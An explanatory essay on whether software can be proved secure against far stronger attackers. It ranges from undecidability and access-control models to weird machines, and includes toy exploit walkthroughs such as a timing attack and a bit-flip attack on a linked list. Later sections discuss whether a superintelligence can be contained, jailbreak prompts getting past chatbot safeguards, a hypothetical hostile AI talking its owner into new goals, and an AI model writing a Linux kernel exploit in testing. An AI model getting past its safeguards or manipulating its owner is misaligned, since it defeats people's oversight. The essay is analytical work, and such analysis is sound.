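# Can software be made secure? The defensibility hypothesis and the limits set by computation

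## What the defensibility hypothesis claims

Computer security is the work of keeping computers doing what their owners want when somebody else wants otherwise. Many security problems come from mistakes in software. Attackers find the mistakes, defenders fix them, and programmers make new ones. After decades of this, many people in the field doubt that it can end. The defensibility hypothesis is the claim that people can nonetheless build useful software, at a bearable cost, that even a much more capable attacker cannot break. The opposing view, called the attacker-always-wins scenario, is that something in the nature of computing guarantees a capable enough attacker a way in, whatever the defender does.

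The disagreement is older than today's AI, but AI has sharpened it. "A much more capable attacker", which used to mean a foreign intelligence service, may now mean a machine that finds flaws better than any person can.

### A server that checks passwords

Take a small mail server with a list of user names and passwords. Someone sends it a name and a password over the internet. If the pair is on the list, the server opens that user's mailbox, and otherwise it refuses. (Real servers store passwords in scrambled form, which doesn't matter here.)

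Suppose the programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory for the incoming password and forgot to check its length. A longer password spills into the neighboring memory, which holds the server's record of whether this visitor has logged in. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to forbid. An exploit is an input or sequence of actions that turns a vulnerability into control, theft or damage. Here the exploit is a password of 65 bytes or more whose extra bytes change the record to "yes". A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, in this case one line that refuses passwords longer than 64 bytes.

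Whether the patched server is now secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, do and spend. In one threat model for the mail server, the attacker might have read the source code, be able to send a million messages a second for a year, and be unable to touch the machine. Assuming that the attacker has the source code is sensible even when the code is secret, because Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects that AI tools will soon find flaws using only a copy of the shipped product. Other attackers call for other threat models. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) follows a common division of attackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. An insider who administers the mail server and can read the password list does not need a vulnerability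 to attack it.

It also depends on what the owner meant to forbid. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do, such as "open a mailbox only to someone who has sent its password". This example doesn't cover how long the server takes to respond. Suppose the server compares passwords one character at a time and refuses at the first wrong one. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can time refusals precisely enough can work out the password one character at a time. If passwords are 12 characters long and each character is one of 62 letters and digits, this takes at most 12 × 62 = 744 guesses, and the server obeys its specification throughout. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) argues more generally that people can reason about software only through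 a model of its behavior, and that an attack can succeed while every property in the model still holds.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the mail server, this includes the operating system, the processor, and the compiler that translated the source code into machine instructions. A flaw in any of them can give an attacker access to the mailbox, even if the server's own code is perfect.

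### Maximum achievable security

The two sides' disagreement can be stated exactly once three things are fixed. The function F is what the software must do for its users. The cost budget c is the most the defender will accept in hardware, lost speed and inconvenience to users for an implementation of F. The attacker budget A is a threat model with specific amounts for the attacker's resources.

Now take every implementation of F that costs at most c. For each one, find the attack within A that has the best chance of success. Then pick the implementation for which that chance is lowest. Maximum achievable security is 1 minus that lowest chance:

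$$S(F, c, A) = 1 - \min_{I}\ \max_{a}\ \Pr[\text{attack } a \text{ breaks implementation } I]$$

The defender first commits to a program. The attacker then chooses an attack, knowing exactly what the program is but not the random choices made when it runs, such as the passwords.

The mail server gives a feel for the numbers. If passwords are 12 random letters and digits, there are 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, of them. An attacker who makes a million guesses a second for a year makes about 3 × 10¹³ guesses. Against a flawless server, guessing at one account succeeds about one time in a hundred million, and intelligence doesn't help. Give the attacker a thousand times as many guesses, and two more characters in each password more than make up for it. (The server could also lock an account after ten wrong guesses. But then anybody could lock anybody else out, so this is a different F.)

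Against the server with the missing length check, the best attack takes one message and always works. The definition takes the maximum over every possible attack, including those no human has thought of, so the flaw counts even though nobody has found it yet, however hard it is to find. This standard would be unreasonable for judging a product on sale today, but it seems right if the worry is an attacker far more capable than the defender.

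Cryptographers already define security in roughly this way. They treat the attacker as an arbitrary algorithm with limited resources and ask what any such algorithm could do. *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (2015) doubts that this can yet work for software exploitation, because new kinds of attack keep overturning defenders' assumptions. In return-oriented programming, for example, the attacker strings together fragments of code already in the program instead of injecting new code. The paper proposes defining explicit classes of attacker and arguing about each. Its objection is a good one against a threat model that lists the attacker's techniques, but has less force against one that allows any sequence of messages, since the messages that set off a return-oriented attack are still messages. The objection does apply to timing attacks, because they give the attacker a new way of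 observing the server, which no list of permitted messages covers.

The password example isn't the only case where the rate at which c must grow with A favors the defender. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models many attackers who probe layered defenses and learn from their failures. Its safety condition depends only on the logarithm of the number of attackers, which is about 11.5 for a hundred thousand attackers, so small improvements in several defenses together can offset a huge increase in attackers. This result assumes that each attempt has only a small chance of getting through a layer, so it doesn't cover an exploit that works every time.

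The defensibility hypothesis is that, for some useful functions F and some costs c that a defender can afford, S stays close to 1 even when the attacker can spend far more than the defender. In the attacker-always-wins scenario, for every useful F and every c that a defender can afford, a budget within an attacker's reach is enough to drive S toward 0.

How much the hypothesis claims depends on what counts as "useful". A server that refuses everyone is perfectly secure but useless. The hypothesis is nearly trivial if a password checker counts as useful, and becomes interesting when F is a web browser, a hospital's records system or a phone. Intermediate positions are possible, since S might be high for some of these and low for others.

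"Defensibility hypothesis" is not a standard name in the field, but "defensibility" has a technical use. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) defines it as an index that compares the expected damage from an attack before and after defense, to help policy makers decide where to spend money. The index measures how much a given system gains from being defended, not whether a different system doing the same job could have kept the attacker out.

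### What people can change

People argue about whether insecurity is a fixed feature of the world or something that effort can change. The definition shows that both sides have hold of something. Once F, c and A are given, S is a mathematical fact, like the length of the shortest route through a list of cities. No amount of engineering moves it. (It can still be a fact that nobody knows. If the mail server uses encryption, S may depend on whether certain mathematical problems are as hard as they look.)

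But people choose which implementation to run, and the one they run may be far worse than the best one possible. The two are easy to confuse. *Escaping Cantor's Find-Fix Cycle* (Momot, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jonathan Spring for the view that "there will always be more vulnerabilities in a given piece of software". Even if that's true, it applies to software that somebody has already written. S is about the best program that anyone could write for the same job, which may look nothing like the existing one.

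People also choose c and F, and the choice of F probably gets less attention than it should. If the mail server lets users reset a forgotten password through a second email account, anyone who controls that second account can get in. This lowers S, and better code can't raise it again, because the server is now designed to let that person in. Of the three quantities, only A is mostly outside the defender's control, though as Lohn discusses, the few organizations that own the strongest AI models might be able to restrict who uses them to attack.

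### Existence, reachability, adoption

"Can software be made secure?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether a secure program for the job exists (existence), whether anyone can find it and check that it's secure without using too many resources (reachability), and whether people will then use it (adoption). The defensibility hypothesis is that the answers to the first two are yes. It doesn't cover adoption, so it could be true even if criminals broke into hospital systems every week because the hospitals weren't using secure software.

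Existence is the question that S answers. For the mail server it is hardly in doubt, if the trusted computing base holds up.

Reachability is harder, mostly because it is hard to check that a program is secure. A secure program and a program with one undiscovered flaw behave identically in everyday use. Years without a break-in are some evidence of security, but weak evidence if the next attacker will be much better than the previous ones. A defender wants an argument that covers every possible input. The strongest kind is formal verification, which means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification. This has been slow and expensive. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI models have become so good at mathematical proof that verification can now scale up to ordinary software. Galois is a verification firm with an interest in that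 conclusion, but the premise about proof is sound. Easier proofs don't by themselves supply good specifications, though, and *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) argues that a specification never captures exactly what people want.

In *Dichotomies*, Ellis (2026) thinks AI could rewrite a lot of today's deployed software within 18 months, but does not think anyone could put the new versions into use in that time. Somebody has to install them, retrain staff, and find out what else depended on the old software's quirks.

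Financial incentives matter too, because a company that ships secure software bears the whole cost itself, while one that ships insecure software passes much of the damage on to other people. In a reply to the forum question *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, discussed below, a commenter called jbash, who reports about 25 years of full-time security work, argues that safe code has to be cheaper than unsafe code, and cheaper by next quarter. Another reply in the thread roughly estimates that software failures cost the world perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas building everything to verified standards would take five to ten times as long and cost trillions. The incentive problem doesn't depend on these figures, which are guesses and assume that human developers do the work. Galois expects AI to overturn that assumption.

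### Early positions

Several well-known statements about whether security is possible look like flat contradictions. Many of them turn out to answer different questions.

The most pessimistic view comes from Steven Bellovin's *Computer security* (2001), a two-page essay in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Bellovin wrote that most security problems come from buggy software. Bellovin concluded that we can't have secure systems until we can build correct ones, and "we don't know how to accomplish this, and probably never will". As evidence, the essay lists proposed solutions that hadn't worked, including structured programming, high-level languages and formal methods. Bellovin's claim is therefore mainly about reachability, and is extrapolated from the record up to 2001.

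The argument also has a gap, because a program can be wrong in many ways without being insecure. A mail server that puts the wrong date on every message is buggy, but the bug doesn't let anyone into someone else's mailbox. Security requires only that the program never do forbidden things, which may be much easier to get right. Bellovin's own advice tends to support this view. He notes that even word processors had become part of the trusted computing base, and he recommends splitting the security-sensitive parts of such programs into "small, auditable modules" and designing systems so that an attacker who defaces a brokerage's website still can't reach the accounts. His stated goal was to build "hack-resistant" systems, and he ruled out hack-proof ones.

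Wei Dai, a cryptography programmer, gave a different reason for pessimism in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012): the economics of security favor the attacker "in every field except cryptography". Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written specifically for security, had shipped with holes in their design and code. Dai was answering Nick Szabo, who had argued that people worried about superintelligent AI should work on computer security instead of talking about "friendly" goals. Szabo reasoned that if protection against malware could be as strong as symmetric-key cryptography (in which both parties share one secret key), it wouldn't matter how smart the hostile software was. Dai had once thought something similar, and had started a widely used cryptography library partly for that reason.

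That evidence concerns what programmers had managed to produce with the money and tools they had, so it bears on reachability and adoption but not on existence. Cryptography is an exception because it gives the defender an enormous advantage for little effort, provided that certain unproved beliefs about computation are true. A large part of the hypothesis concerns whether ordinary software can ever give the defender a similar advantage.

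Dai's second argument is more fundamental. Suppose someone builds an impregnable fortress, and a hostile AI then talks the owner into new goals with a brilliant but false argument. Whether the fortress kept its owner secure depends on whether the owner was subverted, and Dai thought that nobody could define "subverted" without saying what the owner's goals are. In the terms used here, there may be no agreed specification of a break for some functions F, in which case S has no definite value. This is a much smaller problem for a mail server than for a personal assistant with access to someone's whole life.

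James Koppel, a programming-languages researcher who posts as Darmani, took the opposite side in the forum question *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*. "Unhackable systems are very possible", Koppel wrote, because vulnerabilities don't occur everywhere by nature and "someone has to put them there". Koppel's examples were a verified hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine), a sandbox called RockSalt for confining untrusted code, and seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Koppel added that none of them guaranteed anything against attacks on the hardware. The examples show that developers have achieved high assurance for certain small, central components, but they are weaker evidence about something as large as a browser. jbash replied that "unhackable" oversells the idea, because someone would have to specify correct behavior for every part of a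 big system that keeps changing.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the most careful version of the optimistic case in 2025. Lohn argues that an AI that surpassed the best human experts would still face hard limits. It could not guess a random password faster than its computing power allows, or carry data out of a network faster than the connection can transmit it. If defenders have proved a piece of software secure, even a superintelligent AI could not break it directly as long as the proof's assumptions hold, for instance that the hardware is reliable. Defenders could then turn to what Lohn calls "the smaller job of protecting the assumptions".

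Lohn doesn't show that it really is smaller, and also thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would be more likely to find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions than to break the limits. The paper's examples of limits that AI probably won't break include the halting problem and Rice's theorem, two results about questions no program can answer in general. The claim that the attacker must always win usually starts from these same results.

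## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

The halting problem limits both attackers and defenders, and it doesn't settle which side wins. Lohn counts it among the limits that even a superintelligent attacker would face, while people who think the attacker must win usually count it as a limit on the defender.

### No checker works on every program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

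The proof assumes that some program H can always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then build another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would stop if given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist.

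Whether a program is secure is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. The proof starts with a flawless version of the mail server, any program T and any input I. We add a background task to the server that runs T on I in a sealed-off part of memory and opens every mailbox to everyone if T ever stops. The modified server is then secure exactly when T runs forever on I. An algorithm that could tell whether any program is secure could therefore also tell whether any T stops on any I, which is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with "harm humans" in place of "open every mailbox".

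Rice's theorem (1953) extends undecidability to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a given behavior and others don't, no algorithm can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. It's easy to check whether the word "password" occurs in the source code, but whether the program will ever print that word is undecidable. Another undecidable question is whether a program accepts exactly one input, which Alfonseca and colleagues call the "password checker problem".

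These theorems assume unlimited memory, but real computers have a finite amount. A program on a real computer must eventually either stop or return to a state it has been in before, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, one could answer any question about the program by running through all its states. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so running through them all is impractical.

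### A builder needs only one program

The theorems show that every checker misjudges some program or never gives an answer on it. For attackers to always win, every useful program would need to have an attack that works against it. That doesn't follow from the theorems, because a builder can choose which program to write and needs only one that does the job and comes with a proof that it's secure. Nobody would write the server with T in the background except to prove a theorem.

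A recent result in mathematics gives an idea of how much people can decide case by case. The fifth "Busy Beaver" value is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) with five internal states and two symbols can take before stopping, when started on a blank tape. Finding it requires solving the halting problem for every such machine. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, did this for all 181,385,789 machines they needed to consider, and a computer checked the proof. The answer is 47,176,870. In 1990 the researcher Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this value.

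Since no single method could work on every machine, the collaboration wrote many partial ones, each of which worked on a large family of machines. Most of these methods use over-approximation. To prove that a machine never stops, one finds a set of configurations that contains the starting one and is larger and simpler than the exact set the machine will pass through. One then shows that no step leads out of the set and that the machine doesn't stop anywhere inside it. The same approach works for security, with "a stranger is reading the mailbox" in place of "the machine stops". Thirteen machines could not be settled by any of the general methods and needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had cited about 40 unresolved five-state machines to illustrate how hard it would be to contain a superintelligence, and all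 of those machines now have proofs.

Some individual programs are much harder. There is a 744-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Nobody knew whether it stops until last month, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, so the machine runs forever. A 748-state machine stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If they don't, it runs forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms.

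There are programs whose security cannot be proved, and a builder has to avoid them. This seems easy for most jobs, but not for those that require the kind of checker that undecidability rules out. For example, no one can build a virus scanner that blocks every harmful program and admits every harmless one.

### A loop that defeats analysis

Suppose that the mail server's specification also requires it to answer every message, since a server that hangs locks everyone out. And suppose that, for some reason, the programmer has each visitor send a whole number n of up to 100 digits, and has the server run this loop before it replies:

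```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3n + 1
```

Starting from 6, the loop goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and reaches 1 after eight steps. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop reaches 1 from every positive starting number. People have checked this up to about 2 × 10²¹, but nobody has proved it. In autumn 2026, ProofAtlas, a site that collects computer-checked mathematics, still described the full conjecture as open. Defenders therefore can't currently rule out that some 100-digit number never reaches 1, and an attacker who found such a number could freeze the server with one message.

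Now rewrite the loop:

```
repeat at most 10,000 times:
    if n is 1:     answer the visitor and stop
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3n + 1
refuse the visitor
```

A very simple checker can verify that this program always finishes. It only has to confirm that every loop has a maximum number of repetitions written into the code and that no function calls itself, which it can do from the text without analyzing the arithmetic. The server's security no longer depends on the Collatz conjecture, which remains open.

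The rewritten server behaves slightly differently, because it would turn away a visitor whose number needed 10,001 steps. A typical 100-digit number needs about 2,400 steps, so this would almost never happen. A server that takes a year to answer is already useless, so a cap on running time rarely takes away anything users need.

### Refusing some good programs

Type systems apply the same idea to properties other than stopping. A type system's rules label each value in a program, for example as a number or as text of at most 64 bytes, and the compiler rejects the program unless it can confirm that the labels are consistent. A language for mail servers might forbid copying a password into a 64-byte space unless the compiler can confirm that the password fits. The server with the missing length check would not have compiled in that language.

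But the compiler would also reject some safe servers. For example, another part of the program may have already checked the length in a way that the compiler can't follow. The programmer then has to add a redundant check, which takes some typing and adds a few billionths of a second per message.

Undecidability makes some refusals of this kind inevitable. A checker that always gives an answer and never accepts an insecure program must refuse some secure ones, because otherwise it would be the impossible checker. The defender needs to know whether useful programs can be rewritten in a form that the checker accepts, and how much this adds to the cost budget c, but computability theory doesn't settle either question.

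*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes an encouraging precedent. A programming language's grammar is ambiguous if it allows a program to be read in two different ways. It's undecidable whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but a practical test called LR(k) never passes an ambiguous one. A grammar that fails the test may still be unambiguous, and there is no general way to tell. This turned out to matter little, since most programming languages have grammars that pass.

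### Who can end up with access to a file?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman brought up grammars because they had found a similar situation in computer security. They modeled an operating system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program, a column for each file, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns.

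In one of their examples, Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it. Before doing so, Sam might like to know whether some later sequence of commands could pass that right on to a person who shouldn't have it. Roughly, the system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it. (For a sensible answer, one leaves out the people Sam trusts, who could leak the right but won't.)

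Each command is very simple and has no loops, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine. Each user stands for one square of the machine's tape and "owns" the user that stands for the next square. Special rights record the symbol on each square and the machine's position and state. The commands update these rights to match each step of the machine, creating a new user whenever the simulation requires more tape. A particular right appears in the table if and only if the machine stops.

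They also looked at restricted systems. If each command may perform only a single operation, an algorithm can decide safety, but this excludes nearly every realistic system, because creating a file and recording its owner already takes two operations. If commands can't create anything, safety is also decidable, but the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the table. Safety remains undecidable under other restrictions, even if nobody can ever take a right away, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

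Safety is much easier to decide in some other designs. Jones, Lipton and Snyder also presented a system in 1976, and an algorithm can decide its safety in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable in the common kind of scheme where a file's owner decides who else may use it. For the Graham–Denning scheme, apparently the first of this kind, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size. They suggest that people believed the myth because they confused these schemes with the far more general 1976 model in which safety is undecidable.

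The 1976 paper contained two mistakes, one in the proof about single-operation commands and the other in an argument linking two versions of the safety question. Tripunitara and Li (2006) found and repaired both in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, and the main undecidability result stands.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification", who would simply have to work on restricted or individual cases. But they also pointed out an asymmetry that favors the attacker. Among systems with single-operation commands, every unsafe system has a fairly short proof that it is unsafe, which is a list of the commands that leak the right. There is probably no comparable guarantee for safe systems. An attacker can demonstrate an attack by carrying it out, while a defender may have a safe system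 and no manageable proof that it is safe. Defenders can get around this by choosing a design with its proof in mind from the start.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

The best-known attempt to draw a security conclusion from the halting problem is a paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 version, argued that containment is impossible in principle. The abstract of the 2021 version narrows this claim to "total containment".

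"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" models a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when R would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. The paper assumes that R can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that R's programming language includes an instruction, HarmHumans(), that does harm. R might therefore run an arbitrary program T and execute HarmHumans() if T stops. Deciding whether R will do harm then requires deciding whether T stops. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so none can carry out the control strategy in every case.

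They grant that approximate methods with a small error rate might still be possible. They also consider formal verification, but argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine restricted in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply accepts the mathematics but objects that engineers study particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The reply also argues that people could build a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, contrary to the assumption that it could run any program at all. It concedes that complex AI systems may still be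 very hard to predict in practice.

The point about particular programs isn't enough. Harrison and colleagues also described one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety across all starting tables. Similarly, an AI that will run any code is one particular program, and its behavior across all inputs is undecidable. The reply therefore depends on the claim that a superintelligence needn't run arbitrary code. That is probably true, but it would be a major restriction, since an AI that writes and tests software constantly runs programs that nobody has analyzed.

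The definition of containment is a weaker premise. Alfonseca and colleagues require the control strategy to block a run if and only if it would do harm. Someone guarding a dangerous machine would accept blocking some harmless runs too, and the proof doesn't apply once that is allowed. A box that blocks everything contains every program without predicting anything. A less drastic guard could let R run but remove the HarmHumans() instruction, or inspect each action as R attempts it and refuse the forbidden ones. It wouldn't need to know whether T ever stops.

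The impossibility proof itself depends on a box of this kind. It needs the program T to be harmless while it runs, whatever T is, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. They therefore assume that any program is contained as long as it has no way to act.

The remaining question is whether a contained superintelligence could be useful, and they are right that complete isolation would throw away the benefits. An AI that only gives advice can do harm through the advice, and nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice for a guard to enforce. That is a serious problem, but it's the same one Dai raised about the word "subverted". It comes from the lack of a specification and would be just as bad if the halting problem were decidable.

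### Prompts that get past an AI's safeguards

A newer impossibility argument concerns the safeguards meant to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for making a bomb. Attackers get around them with carefully worded requests, a practice called jailbreaking. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of safeguards can stop every such request. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publicized the result in June 2026 after a journal published it.

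The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which implies that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and together they can print only finitely many prompts. So if a policy blocks infinitely many prompts, infinitely many of them can be printed only by programs longer than n bits. If a checker could verify a proof that even one blocked prompt x has this property, a program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker approved one, then print that prompt. The only part of this program that depends on n is n itself, which takes about 20 bits to write down if n is a million. For large n, a program much shorter than n bits would therefore have printed x,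 which contradicts what the checker verified. So for large n, the checker can never verify that a blocked prompt has this property, although infinitely many do.

The argument is sound up to this point. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, which doesn't follow. The unprovable statements are about how long a program has to be to print x, not whether x is harmful, and x is by definition a prompt that the policy already blocks. A filter that refuses every prompt meets all the theorem's conditions and lets nothing through. Such a filter is useless, but one that admits only a hundred approved questions would have some use, and the theorem doesn't provide a way past it either.

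The conclusion may well be true of chatbots that accept free text, for reasons that have little to do with Gödel. Vassilev's example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and nobody can write a complete rule for telling them apart. The paper also cites better evidence than the theorem, a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

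Even on Vassilev's reading, the proof does not help attackers find a prompt that works. NIST recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks themselves and updating their safeguards, and that they plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

None of this applies to an ordinary program with a precise specification. The mail server must open a mailbox only to someone who has sent its password, and a string of 12 characters either matches the stored password or doesn't. There are too many possible messages to test one by one, as there are with prompts, but a proof can cover every message at once. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof, but "this server is secure" need not be one of them, because the builder can choose a server whose security can be proved.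 This would change if the owner let a chatbot decide who may read which mailbox, because whether the server had worked correctly would then depend on what somebody's sentence meant.

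## How a bug becomes an exploit, and when exploitation is impossible

The attack in the mail-server example was easy because the overlong password directly overwrote the login record. Most bugs give an attacker much less, such as the ability to change one number in memory to a value with no obvious use. Skilled attackers can often exploit these bugs too, but for a long time their understanding of why this works was mostly folklore. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 paper by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, gives a general account of why it works. It also describes a small program that provably stays secure even if an attacker corrupts its memory.

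### The accidental machine

A programmer starts with a fairly simple machine in mind. A mail server, for instance, has states such as "waiting for a password" and "showing Alice's mailbox", and rules for moving between them. The programmer then writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate this machine, but the computer has many possible states that correspond to nothing in the design. Dullien calls a state weird if it neither represents a state of the intended machine nor occurs on the way from one intended state to another.

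A computer can enter a weird state through a programming mistake (probably the most common cause), a hardware fault, or a damaged copy of the program. The program usually keeps running its normal steps, even though the memory no longer holds what those steps were written to handle. Each new message sets off more of these steps, so an attacker can steer the computer through a series of weird states by choosing the messages. The messages then act as a program, with the server's own routines as its instruction set. This accidental computer is called a weird machine, a term that *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) traces to the researcher Sergey Bratus. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that violates one of the intended machine's security properties.

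Dullien thinks Turing-completeness is the wrong test of a weird machine's power, though researchers often use it. A Turing-complete machine could compute anything a computer can, given enough memory, but it is useless to the attacker if it can't reach the mailboxes. The mail server's overflow was useful to the attacker even though it needed only one instruction.

Nobody designed the weird machine to be programmed, and its instructions tend to be awkward, so the attacker has to work out what they do. Defenders who want to dismiss a bug as harmless have a harder problem, because they must show that no sequence of messages can cause harm from any weird state the bug can lead to. Dullien lists several bugs that much of the field wrongly judged unexploitable, including one in the Apache web server and random bit flips in memory chips.

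### The same program written twice

Dullien's example is a program that stores secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers, and the program stores the pair. It can hold up to 5,000 pairs. When anyone later sends the same password, the program returns the secret and deletes the pair.

The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. Dullien makes this precise with a game. The attacker interacts with the program for as long as they like, the defender stores a random secret under a random password, and the attacker then interacts with the program again. The probability that the program reveals the secret must be at most the number of messages the attacker sends divided by 2³² (about 4.3 billion).

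At any one moment in the second round, Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program, flip any single bit in memory except in seven protected cells that act as the processor's registers, and resume the program.

One version of the program uses linked lists, a standard way to save searching time. Each entry fills three neighboring cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next entry. The program finds entries by following these addresses.

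Flipping one bit in an address can make it point one cell too far. The program then starts reading the next entry from the wrong cell, so it treats a secret that the attacker stored earlier as a password, and an address as a secret. The attacker knows this "password" and uses it to request the misread entry. The program returns the entry and marks three cells as free, but the third holds the defender's password. Freeing the cells overwrites that password with an address from the program's own bookkeeping, which the attacker can predict. The attacker sends this address as a password and receives the defender's secret.

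Throughout the attack, the program runs only its own code, in an order the programmer intended. Control-flow integrity, a popular defense that keeps a program on its intended paths, would not help.

The other version stores the pairs one after another in a flat array and searches it from the start every time. Dullien proves that the bit flip gives an attacker almost no advantage here. If the program is secure without the flip, an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra messages.

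Suppose the flip changes a stored secret. If the attacker knows the password for that pair, they could have retrieved the secret and stored an altered one in the ordinary way. If they don't know the password, changing the secret doesn't help them retrieve it. The same reasoning applies to a flip that changes a password, since an attacker who didn't know the old password doesn't know the new one either. The attacker needs the 10,000 extra messages to get the altered pair into the right place. They may have to fill up to 4,999 slots with dummy pairs and then empty them, which takes up to 9,998 messages.

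Two kinds of flip lead to weird states. One leaves two pairs with the same password, and the other leaves a pair whose secret is zero. But each resulting weird machine can only stay in the same kind of weird state or return to a normal one, and even without the flip, an attacker could have obtained everything it outputs.

The flip is therefore worth at most 10,000 extra guesses, which raises the attacker's chance of success by about 1 in 430,000. (Dullien states the result as an advantage of less than one bit, meaning that the flip doesn't even double the attacker's odds. This doesn't quite follow for attacks shorter than 10,000 messages, but the bound on extra guesses does.)

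The guarantee also covers only the game Dullien defined, in which the defender stores a secret and never collects it. When somebody collects a secret, the flat-array program sets the password to zero but leaves the old secret in memory. An attacker who flipped one bit of that zero would give the old secret a new password, such as 1 or 2, and could then use it to collect the secret again. Erasing the secret along with the password would fix this.

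### Which bugs are exploitable

Although the two versions do the same job, a fault that is disastrous in the linked list is almost harmless in the flat array. Nearly any pattern of bits in the flat array is something a user could have stored legitimately. In the linked list, the program uses some numbers to interpret others, so one wrong bit can change the meaning of everything after it. The flat array is slower, because the program may have to look through all 5,000 slots to answer a message.

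This is an existence proof for a toy program and a single flipped bit, but many real bugs let an attacker overwrite far more. Dullien thinks that in ordinary software, an attacker with enough time to prepare can usually exploit memory corruption, even if the program does little more than maintain a linked list.

Experience with real software fits this view. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a model from the AI company Anthropic. In one test, the model turned a known bug in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system into a working exploit. An automated tool had classified the bug as an improper read, but it also let an attacker change individual bits of the kernel's memory. A 2003 mistake in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, was harmless until programmers reorganized the surrounding code in 2010,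 which turned it into a vulnerability.

The model also found many ways to make the Linux kernel write out of bounds, including some that an attacker could trigger remotely. It couldn't exploit any of the remote ones, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defenses. This failure is useful evidence about those defenses, but much weaker than Dullien's proof, because another attacker might succeed.

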